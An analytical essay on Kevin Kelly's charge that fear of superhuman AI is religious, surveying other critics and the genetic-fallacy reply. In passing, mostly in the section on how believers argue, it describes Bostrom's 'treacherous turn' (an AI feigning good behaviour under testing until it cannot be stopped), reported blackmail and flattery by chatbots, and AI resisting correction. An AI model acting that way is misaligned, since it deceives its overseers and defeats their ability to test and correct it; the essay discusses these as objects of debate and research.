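# Kevin Kelly's charge that fear of superhuman AI is a religious belief, and the genetic-fallacy reply

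## What did Kevin Kelly argue, and where does religion enter his argument?

In April 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, published an essay against the idea that artificial intelligence will soon surpass humans and take over. He called the idea a myth, closer to religion than to science. Other writers have made the same charge, and defenders of the idea usually reply that a belief may resemble a religion, or even descend from one, and still be true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of judging a belief true or false merely by its origin.

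*Superhuman AI*, or *superintelligence*, means an AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks that matter. An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which AIs design better AIs, so that their abilities grow ever faster. The *Singularity* is an expected point at which machine intelligence transforms the world in unpredictable ways, and Kelly calls the people who expect it "Singularitans". *AI risk* here means the claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In 2023 most of the major figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*).

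### One essay under two titles

"The AI Cargo Cult" and "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" are the same essay by Kelly, though they are often mistaken for two. Backchannel, an online technology magazine linked to Wired, published it on 25 April 2017 as "The AI Cargo Cult", with the other title underneath. Two days later, Kelly reposted it on his blog, The Technium, under only the second title. The group blog Boing Boing (2017) quoted from it that same day under the first title. Long Now, a foundation for long-term thinking that Kelly co-founded, recommended the "widely-shared" essay to its readers.

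Kelly begins with the question he hears most often at his talks, which is whether AIs will become so much smarter than us that they take all our jobs and resources, and humans go extinct. He names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among the people who think this very likely could be true, and mentions a conference panel of nine experts who all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. He finds five assumptions in this scenario and counters them with five claims of his own, which he calls "heresies" and thinks are better supported.

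| | Assumption Kelly attacks | Kelly's "heresy" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| 2 | We will build AIs with a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| 3 | We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit any copy of human thinking in another medium |
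| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly calls the fifth assumption "thinkism", a word he had used in a 2008 essay. He spends most of the 2017 text defending the right-hand column. Whether that defence succeeds is a separate question from what its success would imply about religion.

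### From missing evidence to religion

The religious conclusion comes early, straight after the two lists and before Kelly has argued for any item in them. His reasoning has three steps:

1. The expectation of a superhuman AI takeover rests on the five assumptions.
2. None of the five has any evidence behind it.
3. Therefore the expectation is "more akin to a religious belief", or in Kelly's gloss, "a myth".

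If both premises are true, nobody yet has good grounds for expecting a takeover. But that doesn't show that a takeover won't happen, as Kelly admits when he writes that the assumptions "might be true in the future". It also doesn't show that expecting one is religious, because a belief can lack evidence without being religious. For example, an investor may believe without evidence that a share will recover.

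Kelly needs a further premise to get from "unsupported" to "religious". It must concern how people hold the belief, for example that they are certain of it or would keep it whatever happened. There are hints of such a premise. The nine panellists all thought superhuman AI inevitable, and Kelly calls the view an "orthodoxy" and its holders "believers". But those labels are his own and are not evidence of how other people hold the view. Kelly is a born-again Christian, so he probably does not mean "religious" as a plain insult, which makes it odder that he never says which features of religion he has in mind.

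Kelly reports one exchange with a believer, and if anything it counts against his charge that the belief is religious. He asked Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and best-known forecaster of the Singularity, for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, that the levels therefore arrive at a steady pace, and that his date of 2029 still looked comfortable. Kelly reads this as almost the opposite of an explosion, and he has a point. Still, Kurzweil answered a request for evidence with a mechanism and a date, so he was making a forecast, which may be a bad one but which anyone can check in 2029.

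Kelly's wording suggests a weaker sense of "religious". Near the end he calls the Singularity "a religious idea at this moment and not a scientific one". If new evidence could turn a religious idea into a scientific one, then "religious" means only "without evidence so far", and the third step repeats the second in stronger language. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kelly makes the same complaint without mentioning religion, and his argument is no weaker. He says that AI is not improving exponentially and that the alarm goes beyond the evidence, and he treats the fear that AIs will turn against people as "an engineering problem".

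Kelly's shifting use of the word "myth" helps to obscure the difference between a mistaken belief and a religious one. He first uses it as another name for a religious belief. Soon afterwards he calls a single scale ranking minds from low to high "mythical, like the ladder of evolution", meaning that it is bad biology, since every living species has been evolving for the same length of time. Someone can make that mistake without holding a religious belief. By the end of the essay, he uses "myth" to mean a story about gods and heroes.

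### The AI god and the cargo cult

In the last paragraphs, Kelly stops arguing from evidence and turns to comparison. He writes that he understands "the beautiful attraction of a superhuman AI god". He likens it to Superman, who might exist somewhere in the universe but very probably does not, and whose legend will never die. He then introduces the image behind the essay's first title.

Kelly compares belief in superhuman AI to the cargo cults of Micronesia. He says many isolated islands there first met the outside world during the Second World War, when "alien gods" flew over in noisy birds, dropped food and goods, and never returned. Cults formed to pray for more cargo, and by his account many islanders are still waiting. Kelly argues that superhuman AI "could turn out to be another cargo cult", and that people a century from now may look back on believers who waited decade after decade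 for a machine to deliver goods "of unimaginable value".

Kelly presents the cargo-cult comparison as a possibility and offers no argument for it. It persuades without one because readers already know that the planes in the story do not come back. Anyone who accepts the comparison has therefore accepted that superhuman AI will not arrive, which is the point in dispute. The comparison is also weakest on this point, because the islanders of the popular story pray and wait, and nothing they do could produce an aeroplane, whereas AI companies build machines. Kelly agrees that the machines are real and that by the end of the century they will "remake everything in our lives". Whether such work can lead to superhuman AI depends on his five claims, and the comparison is not evidence for them.

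The cargo cult image also suits hope much better than fear. Kelly's islanders want the planes to land, while people who worry about AI risk want to delay superhuman AI or make it safe before it comes. The cargo cult is closer to the fifth assumption, that a superintelligence will solve our problems for us. Kelly may have noticed the mismatch, since his closing sentence has the AI either shower people with abundance or "smite us into super-slavery (or both)", though nothing in his story of the islands corresponds to the smiting.

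The standard anthropological definition of cargo cults narrows this mismatch a little. Lindstrom (2018), in *Cargo cults*, quotes it from Peter Worsley's 1957 survey. A prophet announces a cataclysm that will destroy everything, after which the ancestors, God, or some other liberating power will bring all the goods people desire and begin an age of bliss. So the movements could expect both catastrophe and plenty, and Kelly left out the catastrophe. But Worsley's cataclysm leads to bliss, while people who fear human extinction don't expect anything good to follow it or believers to survive it.

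Kelly's account also gets other parts of the history wrong. The movements arose mainly in Melanesia (Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands, Vanuatu), not Micronesia, and many began before the war. "Cargo Cults" in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* dates their spread to between 1860 and 1970 and counts as many as 200 reported cults. In 1922 the government anthropologist F. E. Williams investigated one at Vailala in Papua, where people expected their ancestors to return with cargo on ghost steamships. Lindstrom finds that the surviving movements, whose followers Kelly describes as still waiting, have turned into churches and regional political organisations.

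The term "cargo cult" began as an insult. It first appeared in print in November 1945, when Norris Mervyn Bird, a long-time colonial resident, warned in Pacific Islands Monthly that wartime upheaval, more liberal rule and half-understood Christian teaching would unsettle local people. Anthropologists adopted the phrase, then disagreed for decades about what "cargo" stood for. Some took it to mean literal goods such as tinned food, cloth and tools, while others took it to mean a demand for respect, salvation or an end to colonial rule. Lindstrom reports that most anthropologists have now dropped the term as misleading and even embarrassing, though a few still defend it as a label for comparing movements.

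One case in his article doesn't fit the popular story. On the island of Tanna, in what is now Vanuatu, a shadowy figure known as John Frum appeared in the late 1930s, told people to return to their old customs, and predicted material help from America. In 1942 American forces landed in the archipelago to build bases, and the help came. One success among so many failures is little evidence for prophecy, and no ritual on Tanna brought the troops. But an observer in 1940 who dismissed the prediction because of the beliefs associated with it would have been wrong about the outcome.

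Lindstrom has also studied how the phrase "cargo cult" is used outside the Pacific. In *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* (2013), he collects examples of critics who apply it to election campaigns, business plans and computer code, and calls it "a useful literary cudgel". In its simplest popular use, a cargo cult needs only a desire, a group that shares it, and a critic who can dismiss the desire, or the means of satisfying it, as irrational. In the case of AI, the desire and the group are easy to find, but the irrationality needs proof, and calling something a cargo cult assumes it.

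### The concessions and the asteroid

Shortly before these images, Kelly concedes that he could be wrong, since it is still early and somebody might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence or find that intelligence has no limit. He writes that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", although he thinks the evidence makes it highly unlikely. He calls superhuman AI "a remote possible existential threat (and worthy of considering)". He also agrees with the wider aims of OpenAI and others who worry about superhuman AI, who want engineers to build friendly AIs with values that match ours and that the machines will pass on as they replicate.

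Here Kelly treats superhuman AI as improbable, which is hard to reconcile with his stronger claims elsewhere. If "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, then we can't assign any probability to a smarter-than-human AI, even a small one, and nobody could sensibly prepare for it. His policy advice makes sense only if he thinks superhuman AI is unlikely rather than meaningless.

Kelly bases this advice on a comparison with asteroids. An asteroid strike on the Earth would be catastrophic and its probability is above zero, so he thinks people should support the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that works on defending the planet against asteroids. But he doesn't think the possibility of a strike should govern what we do about climate change, space travel or city planning. Similarly, he thinks some people should work on the danger from superhuman AI, but that it is too unlikely to guide science,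 policy and development in general. Many people who worry about AI risk could accept this reasoning but would dispute the probability.

Kelly gives no figure beyond "greater than zero", but the right response depends on how large the chance is. For two disasters of the same size, a chance of one in a hundred makes the expected loss ten thousand times as large as a chance of one in a million. A single modest foundation might be a fair response to the smaller chance and far too little for the larger. Astronomers can base their low estimates on crater counts and tracked orbits, but Kelly has no comparable data for AI. He says himself that we know very little about what intelligence is, which is a poor reason to be confident that the chance is remote.

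The comparison is also weak because the people who decide how to build AI, and how fast, can make a dangerous AI more or less likely, while city planners cannot make an asteroid more likely to hit. Kelly's comparison therefore supports keeping AI risk out of climate policy but gives no reason to keep it out of AI policy. His wish for friendly AI suggests that in 2017 he did not want to exclude AI risk from AI policy altogether.

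Kelly later took a stricter position. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in late 2024 and published in The Technium in 2025, he objects to "doomers" who would regulate on "harms we can imagine rather than harms that are real", and asks that concern about AI be in proportion to its actual harms and benefits. By that rule, the B612 Foundation, which works to prevent asteroid impacts, would struggle to raise money because the impact it aims to prevent has not happened.

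## Who else calls AI risk a religion, and what do they mean?

Other critics are more specific than Kelly about what makes the belief religious. Between them, they make four claims: that its content resembles an apocalypse, that it descends from Christian theology, that its believers behave like a sect, and that they argue in a way no evidence could refute. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and a reply to one often doesn't address the rest.

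### What believers expect

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, gives the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a group of popular-science books, chiefly by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. He compares them in detail with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. The last column of this table adds AI risk for comparison.

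| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die | Companies are building AI they may not be able to control |
| What brings the change | God, by a fixed plan | Evolution and technology, inevitably | People, who could still stop |
| What comes next | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual paradise | A world without humans, or one they no longer control |
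| What becomes of people | They live for ever in angelic bodies | They upload their minds into machines, and simulation brings back the dead | They die or lose power for good |

The first two columns match closely, and Kurzweil probably wouldn't object, since he calls his own work a "spiritual quest" and has written about the need for a new religion. The match isn't perfect, because Kevin Warwick, another author in the group, expects people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies. Geraci and Robinson also recall Noreen Herzfeld's 2002 objection that advocates of a posthuman future were at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

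Geraci draws the likeness without claiming that it refutes the forecasts. He leaves open whether they are accurate and notes that many experts find them plausible. He cares about public debate and public money, and wants people to know when a case for funding robotics relies on a promise of salvation. He contrasts the West with Japan, where in Shinto manufactured things can have sacred power, as natural things do. Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories received their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. If religious background shapes which stories about robots people like, then the popularity of mind uploading among Western readers is poor evidence that it will happen, though it isn't evidence against it either.

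The comparison fits AI risk much less well. An apocalypse is good news for the faithful, and Moravec and Kurzweil promise their readers immortality, but people who warn of extinction offer no reward. A critic can reply that many of the same people expect enormous benefits from an AI with the right values, so humanity faces either paradise or destruction, which does resemble a last judgement. But there God sorts people by their faith or conduct, while here everybody shares one fate, which depends on engineering and on how fast companies choose to move.

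### Where the ideas come from

In his essay for Noema magazine, *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan is more interested in where the idea of AI risk came from. He is a historian of ideas and a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is hardly hostile to concern about AI risk.

Moynihan finds the closest parallel in late medieval arguments about God's power. Islamic theologians of the Ashʿarite school, and later Franciscans such as William of Ockham, denied that reason could limit what God might do. They came to imagine an agent with unlimited power over matter and minds, whom no human standard could bind. They then distinguished God's "absolute" power, everything he could do, from his "ordered" power, the ways he has chosen to act. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between an unaligned superintelligence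 and an aligned one, whose goals fit human interests.

He also finds forerunners for the opposite camp, the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They remind him of the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who hoped to become godlike by throwing off moral restraint, and of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed that technological civilisation was growing a planetary brain and that the old humanity would have to make way for what came next.

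All this is better evidence that the two sets of ideas are alike than that one came from the other. For the second claim, Moynihan relies on monotheism's general influence on European thought, and he doesn't trace the ideas from reader to reader between Ockham and a present-day AI researcher. Two groups who think hard about an agent far more powerful than themselves might run into the same puzzles independently.

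Even if the ancestry is real, it may not discredit the idea. Moynihan retells a dispute between two German philosophers over whether such an ancestry does. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is secularised eschatology, the Christian doctrine of the last things with God taken out. He thought this made the idea illegitimate, because modern thinkers claim to have broken with dogma and to rely on their own reasons.

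Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the modern idea of progress was not taken from Christianity. The expected end of the world did not come, and over the Middle Ages people came to see history as something they made themselves through accumulated discoveries and inventions. Christianity had also taught Europeans to expect an answer to the question of where history is heading, and they kept asking it after they stopped accepting the Christian answer. Later thinkers tried to answer it by stretching the idea of progress to give history a final purpose, which the idea cannot supply. On Blumenberg's account, a modest belief in progress may be sound even though this inflated version is not.

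Moynihan treats AI in the same way. He defines an apocalypse as an event that completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends that order for good, because the physical universe carries on with nobody left to value anything. In a 2020 book he argued that extinction in this sense is a distinctly modern idea. He still thinks so, though he now suspects that he stretched the idea too far in the book's conclusion. He distrusts the hope that a well-aligned AI will bring history to a perfect final state and settle every question, but he calls the risks "very real". So the argument from inheritance, at least as he uses it, weakens the utopian forecast far more than the warning.

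### How believers behave

In October 2016, Maciej Cegłowski told a web conference in Zagreb that belief in superintelligence was "Religion 2.0". He published the talk as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his site, Idle Words. He spends much of it directly attacking the case for AI risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, also called *Superintelligence*. The rest is for listeners who cannot find the flaw in Bostrom's reasoning.

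Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine robed visitors at the door with an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming. Listeners could take an "inside view" and judge the argument on its merits, or an "outside view" and conclude from the robes, the remote compound and the way the visitors speak in unison that this is a cult. He says AI risk looks bad from the outside. Its believers feel great urgency and need money. They imagine a machine with the powers of God, which will be either benevolent or the Devil, and he counts four ways it is supposed to make people immortal. They also multiply astronomical numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities until no present problem seems worth working on.

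Some of this criticism fairly describes some people. But every campaign against a disaster, including those that turned out to be right, involves urgency and fundraising.

Cegłowski's opening story is a better reply to him than most of his critics have managed. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts of energy, and if the fireball were hot enough for the reaction to sustain itself, it could have spread through the air. A bystander might have taken this for a prophecy of the world ending in fire. The physicists did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety, without mocking the idea or asking what sort of colleague would worry about it. Cegłowski would presumably answer that they understood the laws of nuclear reactions,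 while nobody has comparable laws for minds. He is right, but without such laws nobody can calculate a margin of safety for AI.

Cegłowski's closing comparison also weakens the outside view. He thinks our knowledge of the mind is about where alchemy stood in the seventeenth century, and he points out that physicists can now turn base metal into gold, as the alchemists hoped, although the gold is radioactive. Someone who dismissed transmutation because of the people who believed in it would have correctly predicted that the alchemists would fail, but would have been wrong to conclude that transmutation was impossible.

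In June 2026 Boing Boing recommended the talk again in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* and quoted Cegłowski's line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". The blog left out his 2016 qualifier, "given our current technology", which matters now because the technology has changed in the ten years since.

People use the same label against those who want AI to arrive sooner. Moynihan notes that commentators described the quarrel between accelerationists and their cautious opponents as a "religious schism". Anthony Levandowski founded an actual church devoted to AI. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in February 2021, gave its remaining funds, about $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and announced a revival in November 2023.

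Kelly's own views have also been called religious. A writer for The New Atlantis attacked a Wired essay in which Kelly called mass surveillance unstoppable and suggested that people might as well make it civil by letting everyone watch everyone else. The writer called this outlook a "theology", compared it with a sermon by George Bernard Shaw about a God who is still being made, and complained that Kelly trusts history to turn out well by itself. Accelerationists, people who fear AI, and Kelly, who calls superhuman AI a myth, cannot all be right about the future. If the religious label fits all of them, it doesn't help us choose between their forecasts.

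### How believers argue

A complaint about method is more serious, because it concerns people's reasons for a belief. In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called believers in the Singularity fideists, people who believe on faith. They compared the Singularity with the miracles of Christian doctrine, as a momentous event, distant in time, that nobody can now observe. They argued that belief in such an event needs either a proof from secure premises or good empirical evidence. They found neither, but did not conclude that the Singularity would never happen.

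In *Charlie Stross*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that Bringsjord admits there are arguments for the Singularity and sets out to debunk them. Someone who relies on arguments, the reader objected, is not a fideist, even if the arguments are bad. Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the term "Singularity", had a more interesting answer. He wrote that pure proof is not much use outside mathematics, and that anyone planning for future technology has to work with several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. That seems right, but it means people who expect a Singularity have to say what the signs would be.

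The legal scholar John Danaher drew a more exact parallel in 2015. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* starts from the problem of evil. When a deer dies slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it, the suffering seems pointless. Some argue that it therefore probably is pointless, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is pointless". They say that human minds are limited and that God may have reasons we could never grasp.

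Danaher thinks Bostrom argues the same way. Critics of AI risk propose keeping a new AI in a sealed environment and testing it until they are satisfied that it is benevolent. Bostrom answers that an AI with hostile goals would understand the purpose of the test and behave well until it was too strong to stop. He calls this the *treacherous turn*. He too appeals to a mind much greater than ours to block the inference from how things seem to how they are.

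A sceptical theist who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree therefore loses the reason to intervene, because for all they know the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher thinks the implications of the treacherous turn may be just as hard to limit, because an AI that could hide its intelligence might already exist. His candidates in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing Watson. He thinks this could mean either that the idea is absurd and Bostrom should drop or revise it, or that it is correct and we should be shutting down AI research altogether. Danaher sympathises with the case for AI risk and wants to "debug" it, and he says that legitimate concerns can easily survive his criticism.

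The parallel is good, but Bostrom can answer it. Suppose a safe AI always passes a test and a deceptive one passes with probability *d*. A pass then multiplies the odds that the AI is safe by 1/*d*. If deceptive AIs fail half the time, each independent pass doubles the odds, and if they never fail, we learn nothing from a pass. The worry about a treacherous turn is that *d* gets close to 1 as AIs become more capable. Even then, we could learn plenty from testing weaker systems. Researchers can also study *d*, for instance by training a model to deceive and counting how often their tests catch it, whereas nobody can run experiments like this on the hidden purposes of God.

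The most recent version of the complaint is also the most pointed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that critics accuse their work of destroying the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science. By this they don't simply mean that it is wrong: belief in a flat Earth is wrong, they say, but it at least starts from observation. Their criteria are that Yudkowsky and Soares

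- make claims that nobody can test;
- theorise about idealised, ultrapowerful beings that do not exist;
- rely on long chains of abstract reasoning instead of observation;
- rarely define their concepts, and explain them through allegories;
- argue for an eschatological conclusion, in which humanity either solves alignment or dies out.

Several of these criteria have little to do with method. Any warning about an unbuilt machine concerns something that does not exist, a grim conclusion is a matter of content, and allegory is at most a fault of exposition. The most important criterion is testing, and here Barnett and colleagues ask for something reasonable. They want the theory to predict something about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and do not expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce one.

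The theory is that AIs trained by present methods will end up with strange preferences that nobody intended, much as humans, whom evolution shaped to pass on their genes, ended up loving ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors reply that evolution can act only on the genome, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly, so developers should get roughly what they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares list six pieces of evidence in an online appendix, including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Barnett and his co-authors answer that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail and flattery are human vices rather than alien ones.

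This answer is hard to reconcile with their charge that the theory is untestable. They also maintain that the good conduct of millions of chatbots counts against the theory. If it does, the theory is testable and is doing poorly. They can still complain that its defenders explain every new result after the fact, but that is a criticism of the defenders rather than the theory.

In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader argued that a logical argument is evidence too, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. Another thought the essay had picked a weak target, since a superintelligence need not be alien to be dangerous and only needs goals that differ from people's. A third disputed the point about evolution, arguing that developers also steer training through a simple rule for scoring and updating the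 network, one short enough to fit in a genome, so their control is much coarser than the number of adjustable connections suggests.

A LessWrong user, S.K., went through the essay passage by passage. S.K. says that chatbots don't plot to kill everyone because none of them could succeed, so we can learn little from their good behaviour so far. On the theology passage, S.K. argues that anyone who rejects the book's conclusion must believe that ultrapowerful AIs are impossible, that people can easily align them by testing weaker ones, or that alignment carries over easily from one AI to the next. This misplaces the burden of proof, because a reader can find the case for near-certain doom unproven without believing any of the three. But Barnett and his co-authors also rely on an untested forecast about machines that don't exist, namely that developers will keep catching and fixing problems as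 AIs grow stronger.

Researchers can already test how training shapes behaviour. Suppose a developer trains one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and trains a second directly on the kind of temptation that a safety test contains. The developer then gives both models that test, followed by audits built from quite different situations.

Giving advice is a different task from resisting temptation, so if the first model behaves better throughout, that would suggest that developers can instil a general disposition, as Barnett and his co-authors expect. If the second model improves only on the test, that would be closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, since a developer who looked only at the test score would overrate the model. These outcomes can be checked without a superintelligence, so claims about what training instils are not theology. But neither result would settle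 whether good behaviour reflects good motives, or whether it would last in an AI strong enough to resist correction.

Of the four claims, the ones about content and social form concern how belief in AI risk resembles religion, and the one about inheritance concerns where the belief came from. The claim about method is the only one that concerns evidence, and the only one on which an experiment could change anyone's mind.

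## Does a religious origin or likeness count against a belief?

People who defend the idea of AI risk often answer that its critics commit the genetic fallacy by judging the idea on its origins. The term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s, and Klement traces how its meaning changed in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002). The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used it for the mistake of confusing a scientific theory's history with its logical structure. In *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010), Ward describes the traditional view that people commit the fallacy when they confuse two "contexts", how someone discovered an idea and how it could be justified.

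Research on smoking is a good example. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking with cancer, and Hitler, who hated tobacco, gave his own money to an institute that studied its dangers. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry quickly pointed to the Nazi precedent. But the evidence that smoking causes cancer is overwhelming, and would be just as strong if the Nazis had never existed.

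### The reply and who makes it

Applied to AI risk, the reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The religion charge shows at most that belief in AI risk came from religion or resembles it.
2. A belief can come from religion, or resemble one, and still be true.
3. Therefore the charge does not show that belief in AI risk is false.

The argument is valid, but its first premise doesn't cover the complaint that believers use a theologian's method, so that complaint needs a separate answer. The conclusion gives no reason to believe in AI risk. Even if the conclusion is true, a religious origin or likeness might still make the belief less probable.

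Kelly's critics have mostly attacked his evidence instead of making the genetic-fallacy reply. The clearest version of that reply is *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk and so has a stake in the matter. The paper makes the same argument in substance, though it never uses the term "genetic fallacy". MIRI argues that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can actually do it, and that to tell them apart "you have to look at the arguments and the results". Moynihan takes the same view of the theological echoes he finds.

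MIRI also uses the example of the Wright brothers. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wrights because of that history, without looking at the engineering, would have lost. The example is less helpful than it looks, because someone who bet against every would-be aviator before 1903 would have won almost every time. Whether that was a good policy depends on the odds and the size of the one loss.

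Strictly, the genetic fallacy covers only arguments from origin, such as Löwith's complaint that the idea of progress is Christian doctrine with God removed. Kelly's comparison with a cargo cult and Cegłowski's with robed visitors are arguments from likeness, and if they fail, they fail as weak analogies. The difference matters because we regularly judge new things by their likeness to old ones, often rightly. A critic who argues from likeness has to show that the shared features are connected with being wrong.

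### When origins do matter

At a séance, people rest their fingers on a glass, and it slides from letter to letter, spelling out messages, although nobody feels that they are pushing it. They move it with tiny muscle movements they don't notice, which is called the ideomotor effect. This explanation doesn't prove that there are no spirits, but it removes the reason for believing in them, which was the moving glass. It would be silly to dismiss the explanation as a genetic fallacy.

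Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*. Kahane (2011) sets out its structure in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. The first premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The second is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. It follows that the person's belief is unjustified. For example, if I realise that I chose a belief by tossing a coin, I can't reasonably go on holding it.

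To debunk belief in AI risk by pointing to its origins, a critic would have to show that people hold it because they grew up with stories of the apocalypse, and that those stories would have had the same effect whether or not AI was dangerous. The second claim is plausible, but the first is much harder to establish, because the stories would have to explain the belief without good reasons playing any part. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to relativity. Similarly, childhood sermons about the Last Judgement might explain why somebody first picked up a book about AI risk without explaining why they agreed with it.

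The critic can answer that people found the reasons later, to justify a belief they already wanted to hold. Kahane allows for this, and distinguishes someone who looks for good reasons and finds them from someone whose reasons are as biased as the original belief. A researcher could test which is more common by comparing people raised with and without Christianity who had read the same arguments. A large difference in their beliefs would support the critic. Even close parallels between Ockham's God and a superintelligence are not evidence of this kind.

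The origin of a belief matters most where people can no longer give reasons for it. Kahane is writing about ethics, where people eventually have to rely on intuition, but something similar happens in forecasting. People can give reasons for thinking that a certain way of training AI is dangerous, but they can seldom show why the chance of extinction should be 20% rather than 2%. A taste for apocalypse could easily push their estimate up, and other biases could push it down. Kahane notes that debunking can work against both sides of a dispute. Somebody who earns a living from AI, or who enjoys feeling less gullible than other people, also has motives for dismissing the danger that are unrelated to whether it is real.

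Even a successful debunking shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Klement gives the example of the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is still right half the time. To show from a belief's origin that it is probably false, a critic must show that it came from an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs more often than true ones.

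The many failures of apocalyptic prophecy don't show that it is such a process. A Magic 8 Ball asked every January whether the world would end that year would also have been wrong every time it answered yes, because the world hasn't ended. If we learn that a forecast came from a source like this, we should return to the probability we would have given the event without the forecast.

Klement also describes a case where it is fair to bring up origins. Suppose someone argues that AI risk must be serious because so many leading researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction. This argument relies on the origin of a belief, since it assumes that the best explanation for the researchers' agreement is that they have seen a real danger. A critic may offer a different explanation, such as the appeal of apocalyptic stories or of having the most important job in the world. If that explanation is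 better, the signatures are much weaker evidence, though this reply does not answer arguments about how AIs behave. MIRI invites the reply when it lists ten well-known researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, to show that concern about AI does not look cranky.

### How much is a likeness worth?

MIRI compares two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that it is 5. We can mock both for being clowns, but the objection "what you said implies that 0 = 1" works only against the second, so only that objection helps us find out who is right. MIRI suspects that objections based on how a belief looks are as unhelpful as the mockery. Whether this is true of religious likeness depends on how often true forecasts look religious compared with false ones.

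Suppose, using invented figures, that we give a forecast of catastrophe a 10% chance of being true, and then notice that it looks religious. Suppose also that 80% of true catastrophe forecasts look religious, and 90% of false ones. Out of 1,000 forecasts like ours, 100 are true and 80 of those look religious, while 900 are false and 810 of those look religious. So 80 of the 890 religious-looking forecasts are true, which is about 9%, and the likeness should lower our estimate only slightly.

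Now suppose that only 30% of true forecasts look religious, while 90% of false ones still do. Then 30 of the 840 religious-looking forecasts are true, or about 3.6%. The likeness has cut the probability by nearly two-thirds, but not close to zero.

Choosing between these pairs of figures requires knowing what true forecasts of catastrophe usually look like. A researcher could collect old forecasts, hide how they turned out, and ask judges which ones sound religious. The answer would probably depend on which features the judges looked for. True and false warnings share urgency and fundraising, so the first pair is more accurate for those features. Appeals to revelation and quietly moving the date after each failure should be much rarer among true forecasts, so the second pair is more accurate for those.

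Climate science shows how easily a well-supported warning can attract the label. Its opponents call climate scientists fanatics, as Moynihan notes.

A critic can also easily count the same likeness several times. Movements with prophets often also collect donations and promise immortality, so after noticing one of these features, the critic learns little from the other two. Suppose each feature is a third as common among true forecasts as among false ones. If the three were independent, together they would lower our 10% to about 0.4%, but if they always occurred together, they would lower it only to 3.6%.

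A belief's likeness to religion matters less once we have examined the arguments for it. MIRI accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person, but thinks we can mostly set it aside after hearing the person's arguments. That is right for people who can tell whether the arguments are good. But most of us have been convinced by a false argument before, and a reader who can't check a long argument about machine learning has some reason to keep giving weight to what it resembles.

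### Do people predict the Singularity just in time to be saved?

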